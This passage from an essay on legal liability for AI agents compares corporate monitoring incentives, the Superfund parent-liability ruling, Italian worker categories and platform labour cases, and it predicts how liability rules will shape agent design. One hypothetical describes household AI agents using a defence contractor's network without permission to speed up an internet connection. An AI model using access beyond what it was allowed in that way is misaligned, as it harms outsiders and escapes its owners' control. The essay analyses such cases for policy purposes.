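*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) describes this problem in companies that have to pay for their employees' offences, such as securities fraud, whether or not they tried to prevent them. In its example, five employees offend if the company does not monitor them, and the authorities catch one in five, so the company expects one fine. If the company does monitor them, only three offend, but the authorities catch half of them, so it expects one and a half fines and also has to pay for the monitoring. The company therefore does better by not monitoring, however large the fine.

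Their argument depends on the authorities being able to obtain what the company finds. Their example is Princeton Newport, a securities firm. Prosecutors used its trading records to identify a possible offence and later drew on its taped phone calls.

Arlen and Kraakman distinguish these policing measures from preventive ones, which make an offence harder to commit without making it easier to prove. For AI agents, a $200 spending cap is preventive, while a log that staff review is mostly policing. Strictly liable developers should therefore adopt caps more readily than logs, though nobody has yet tested this prediction.

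One remedy is to excuse companies that monitor properly. In the model, this makes monitoring worthwhile whenever q is above 0.3. But strangers hurt in the remaining accidents receive nothing, and the company has a reason to run too many agents because it does not pay for all the harm they cause. Courts also have to decide what proper monitoring is. Arlen and Kraakman therefore prefer a mixture, with high penalties that are reduced for companies that monitor and report. If companies paid for the harm when they monitored and double when they did not, a company's expected cost would be $16,000 with monitoring and $40,000 × q without it. Monitoring would then be worthwhile whenever q was above 0.4, and a stranger injured by a company that monitors would still receive full compensation.

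A law can also raise q directly by presuming fault when a company has no records, as the EU's product liability directive does in part.

Some evidence suggests that companies already think this way. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes common legal advice to companies not to write dangers down. It cites *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, the Ford Pinto fuel tank case, as one in which internal communication about risks counted against the company. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that companies that suffer cyberattacks sometimes bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and says there is no reason to think AI will be different.

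Negligence law can have the opposite effect. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that transparency reduces the exposure of responsible developers. It relies on a 1932 case in which tugboat owners were liable for storm losses because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. The court held them to what was reasonable, even though most tug owners did not supply radios. A court could treat the lack of logs for an AI agent the same way. Riedl and Desai also note that following robust best practices can sometimes shield a developer from liability.

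What the company does after it finds a problem probably determines which effect is larger. Its records are a legal risk if it knew about a fault and carried on, but they help if it fixed the fault. The model's assumption that monitoring makes liability certain is therefore a worst case. It fits best where the company owes compensation however careful it was, because its records can then be used to prove the claim, while evidence of care does not excuse the company.

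### Pollution after a ruling that protected parent companies

Better evidence for the effect of limited liability comes from toxic waste law. Superfund, a 1980 federal law, makes polluters pay to clean up contaminated sites, which costs an average of about $43 million for each site on the national priority list. When a subsidiary could not pay, regional appeal courts disagreed about whether its parent company had to. Some held parents liable if they had "actual control" of the subsidiary or merely the "ability to control" it.

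The Supreme Court rejected those tests in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). According to FindLaw's *Supreme Court Issues Major Decision Limiting Liability of Corporate Parents Under CERCLA*, a parent is liable if it itself directs the operations that concern pollution. Taking an active part in the subsidiary's general affairs does not make it liable unless a court has grounds to disregard the legal separation between the two companies.

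Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used the ruling as a natural experiment because it gave parent companies new protection in regions where courts had applied the broad tests and changed little elsewhere. They compared plants in the two kinds of region, using federal emissions data on the subsidiaries of 6,953 parent companies. The comparisons are between plants that have the same parent and between plants that use the same chemicals.

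In the five years after the ruling, toxic ground pollution at the newly protected plants rose by about 5 to 9 per cent relative to the others. Pollution-reducing changes to production, such as modified equipment, fell by 15 to 17 per cent. Output and employment did not change measurably, so higher production does not explain the extra pollution. The increase came mostly from financially weaker subsidiaries, whose parents would have been most likely to face their cleanup bills under the old tests.

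This matches the model's prediction that protected owners spend less on prevention, although the effect is modest. The ruling limited what parent companies could lose and also gave them a reason to stay out of decisions about waste, since directing those decisions makes them liable. The study can't fully separate the effects of these two changes. Delaware's draft law on AI-run companies would reproduce only the limit on losses, because owners could intervene without losing their protection.

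Companies also choose where in a corporate group to put risky work. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* describes research by Lee and Bansal on 7,400 American businesses owned by the country's 67 largest chemical groups. Only 6 per cent of the locations did pollution-intensive work, and most of the worst polluters were far down the chain of ownership from the parent. This could have innocent causes, such as groups buying existing companies along with their older plants.

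AI companies can be thinly funded without any special legal form. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) notes that a small company can offer automated legal help to thousands of people, but its assets may not cover even a fraction of the damage from a systematic error. Many such companies also limit their liability in their terms of service.

### Italy's cheaper category

Adding a legal category can change how companies use the existing ones. In 1973 Italy gave some self-employed people access to the labour courts if they worked continuously, and mostly in person, for a client. Aloisi and Miriam Cherry describe how companies came to use this middle category, meant to protect people on the edge of self-employment, as a cheaper way to engage people they would otherwise have hired as employees. When the state introduced pension contributions for the category in 1996, the rate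 was 10 per cent of pay, against about 33 per cent for employees.

Italy's parliament spent years trying to undo the effect. In 2003 it required most of these contracts to be tied to a specific project. In 2015 it abolished project contracts and extended employment protections to people whose work the client organises. Canada's middle category worked better because it widened the group of workers that labour law protected.

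Cherry and Aloisi's account is a legal history and does not estimate how many workers companies moved, but it gives lawmakers a reason to ask who would use a new category for AI agents. A business that is now liable for its software with all its assets could move that software into an AI-run company and be liable for much less. Whether it would do so depends on cost, as companies' use of the new worker category did in Italy. Delaware's draft requires capital and record-keeping in return for limited liability, while an ordinary limited liability company has neither duty.

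### Where the comparison fails

**Workers have their own interests.** Two drivers brought the case that gave Uber's British drivers worker status, nearly 900 New York drivers sent reporters screenshots of lockouts, and drivers in California have formed a union. An AI agent does none of this and has nothing to lose in a lawsuit. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), it "can owe nothing", so someone else, such as the deployer, has to take on the duties that a human agent would owe.

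Enforcement therefore depends on the people an AI agent harms, who may not know that one was involved. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household whose AI agents speed up its internet connection by using a defence contractor's network. Software from several companies took part, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can identify the one that approved the connection. In cases like this, q would be very low, so a company that kept no records would rarely pay.

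Companies also steer people with rewards and the threat of dismissal, as Amazon does through its delivery partners' scorecards. Kolt (2026) argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. This also weakens part of Arlen and Kraakman's reasoning, which assumes that employees offend less when they expect to be caught. Monitoring an AI agent helps mainly if it stops an action in time or leads to a repair. Arbel and colleagues are more optimistic about incentives, because they expect AI-run companies to try to avoid paying damages.

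The platform cases apply more directly when AI agents hire people. On the website RentAHuman, AI agents post tasks for people to do. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent, and the Law Isn’t Ready* (2026) asks who the other party to the contract is, since an AI agent has no legal identity. It could be the developer, the account holder or the website. Once that party is identified, whether the worker is its employee is the same question as in the platform cases.

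**Control over an AI agent protects outsiders.** When Uber loosened its control in California, drivers gained choices they valued, but when a company loosens its control over an AI agent, no worker gains freedom and outsiders lose a safeguard. A legal test that counts only the control a company actually exercises is therefore more dangerous when applied to AI agents than to couriers, because the company can avoid liability by not controlling its agent.

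The older common-law test, based on the right to control, is safer here because a company cannot escape it by leaving that right unused. American law has moved away from this approach in both joint employment and Superfund cases, and pollution rose after the Superfund ruling. In *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?* (2026), the law professor Robert Rhee favours giving owners a reason to watch their AI-run businesses by making them potentially liable to third parties.

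Uber needs drivers to log in when demand is high, so drivers' preferences limit how Uber can treat them. A developer that needs more AI agents can copy existing ones at little cost. An owner can also spread those copies across many small companies, each with few assets.

One safety advantage of copying is that a repair can reach every copy. Suppose 1,000 businesses each use a copy of the agent in the model, and a single $6,000 review finds a fault that the developer can fix for all of them. The review costs $6 per copy and prevents $10 million of expected harm, but a business with one copy would gain only $10,000 of that benefit. This favours making developers pay for faults in their models, as Zucca proposes, instead of relying on each deployer to find them.

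AI-run companies are also a poor match for the small, human-owned firms that employ Amazon's drivers, because AI software is easy to copy. Shruti Rajagopalan's paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), points out that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to Hindu idols and rivers, have always acted through people whom the law can question, prosecute and replace. If an AI manager causes harm, its owner can replace it with another copy of the same software the next day.

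### One prediction for each category

Useful evidence that the law shaped a product is a difference in design between similar products, or similar actions, that fall under different rules. An approval screen or a spending cap alone is not evidence of this. OpenAI's dots, for example, already ask users to confirm purchases made with its wallet.

If the law treats AI agents as tools, developers will probably restrict the agents themselves. *The Agent Economy* (2026) makes the same prediction and describes it as a drawback, because people who are fully liable for an agent will control it tightly and limit what it can do. The prediction can be tested in Europe after the EU's product liability directive starts to apply on 9 December 2026, because the directive covers a family's deleted photos but not a wrongly booked flight. If the prediction is right, developers will add approval steps or narrow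 default permissions more for deleting files and running household devices than for purchases. If the settings for both kinds of action in Europe have changed by about the same amount by the end of 2028, the prediction is wrong. Comparing Europe with America would be less reliable, because a developer may change its product everywhere to avoid maintaining two versions.

Under agency law, liability depends more on what the customer authorised, so developers would probably let AI agents do more and have customers set the limits. Customers would choose their own settings for the controls that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends, such as value ceilings, lists of approved counterparties and approval above a threshold.

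If the final ruling in *Mobley v. Workday* is that a software company becomes employers' agent by rejecting applicants for them, hiring software will probably switch from automatically rejecting applicants to ranking them by criteria employers choose. Uber similarly shifted a decision to drivers when it introduced fare multipliers. The prediction fails if, two years after such a ruling, most vendors still automatically reject applicants using criteria the vendors set.

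Outsiders could check whether the customer controls the software without judging the quality of its decisions. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a standard of care based on an AI agent's design features, such as confirmation steps and interaction logs, partly because judges and juries can examine them without expertise in machine learning. An auditor should also ask how many employers change the default criteria, because a setting that nobody uses is weak evidence that the customer is in charge.

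If a state lets AI-run companies shield their owners from liability, owners are likely to put their riskiest work in those companies and keep capital close to the legal minimum. To test this prediction, a researcher could compare the same AI agent in a shielded company and in a business whose owner is fully liable. If the shielded companies hold capital well above the minimum and cause no more harm per transaction than the other businesses, the prediction is wrong.

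Delaware's proposed trial of AI-run companies would be a poor test. The Delaware General Assembly's draft would require applicants to prove that both they and the AI-run company have adequate capital, describe the risks to outsiders, and report adverse events promptly. These requirements would make participants unusually careful, and the committee would keep their reports confidential. A permanent law would provide better evidence if the state published the number of incidents and each company's capital.

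### Do business needs matter more than the law?

A rival view is that companies design products mainly around business needs and that classification law makes only a marginal difference. The platform cases give this view considerable support. Lyft kept its design under the same law that prompted Uber's changes. Uber adopted a variable fee in California, where its drivers were contractors, and later in Britain, where they were workers. Amazon has to track its vans, whoever employs the drivers, because every parcel on them is due that day.

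Developers of AI agents also have reasons besides the law to add safeguards. They need logs to find faults and improve their software, and customers are unlikely to trust an agent that can spend without limit. If these pressures are strong enough, classifying an AI agent as a tool, legal agent or legal person might affect who pays after an accident but not how companies build it.

Business needs do not explain when and where several changes happened. At first, Uber showed trip details on every offer only in California, starting within weeks of the new law taking effect. Uber Eats and DoorDash moved the tip prompt in New York in the week the city began enforcing its minimum pay, and Uber Eats also stopped offering tipping at checkout in Seattle after that city's law took effect. Customers and couriers elsewhere had much the same needs. Business needs better explain which changes lasted. Uber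 withdrew its drivers' pricing tools when the legal reason for them had gone and riders were rejecting the higher fares.

Arlen and Kraakman note that the market sometimes punishes a company for misconduct, for example when the victims are its own customers, which gives the company a reason to prevent harm even without a lawsuit. A stranger whose shipment an AI agent cancels by mistake can't punish the developer by ending a subscription. If business needs dominate, developers would probably repair faults that hurt paying users much faster than faults that hurt other people, and stricter liability to outsiders would probably do little to close the gap. Developers' repair records would show how much stricter liability narrows it.
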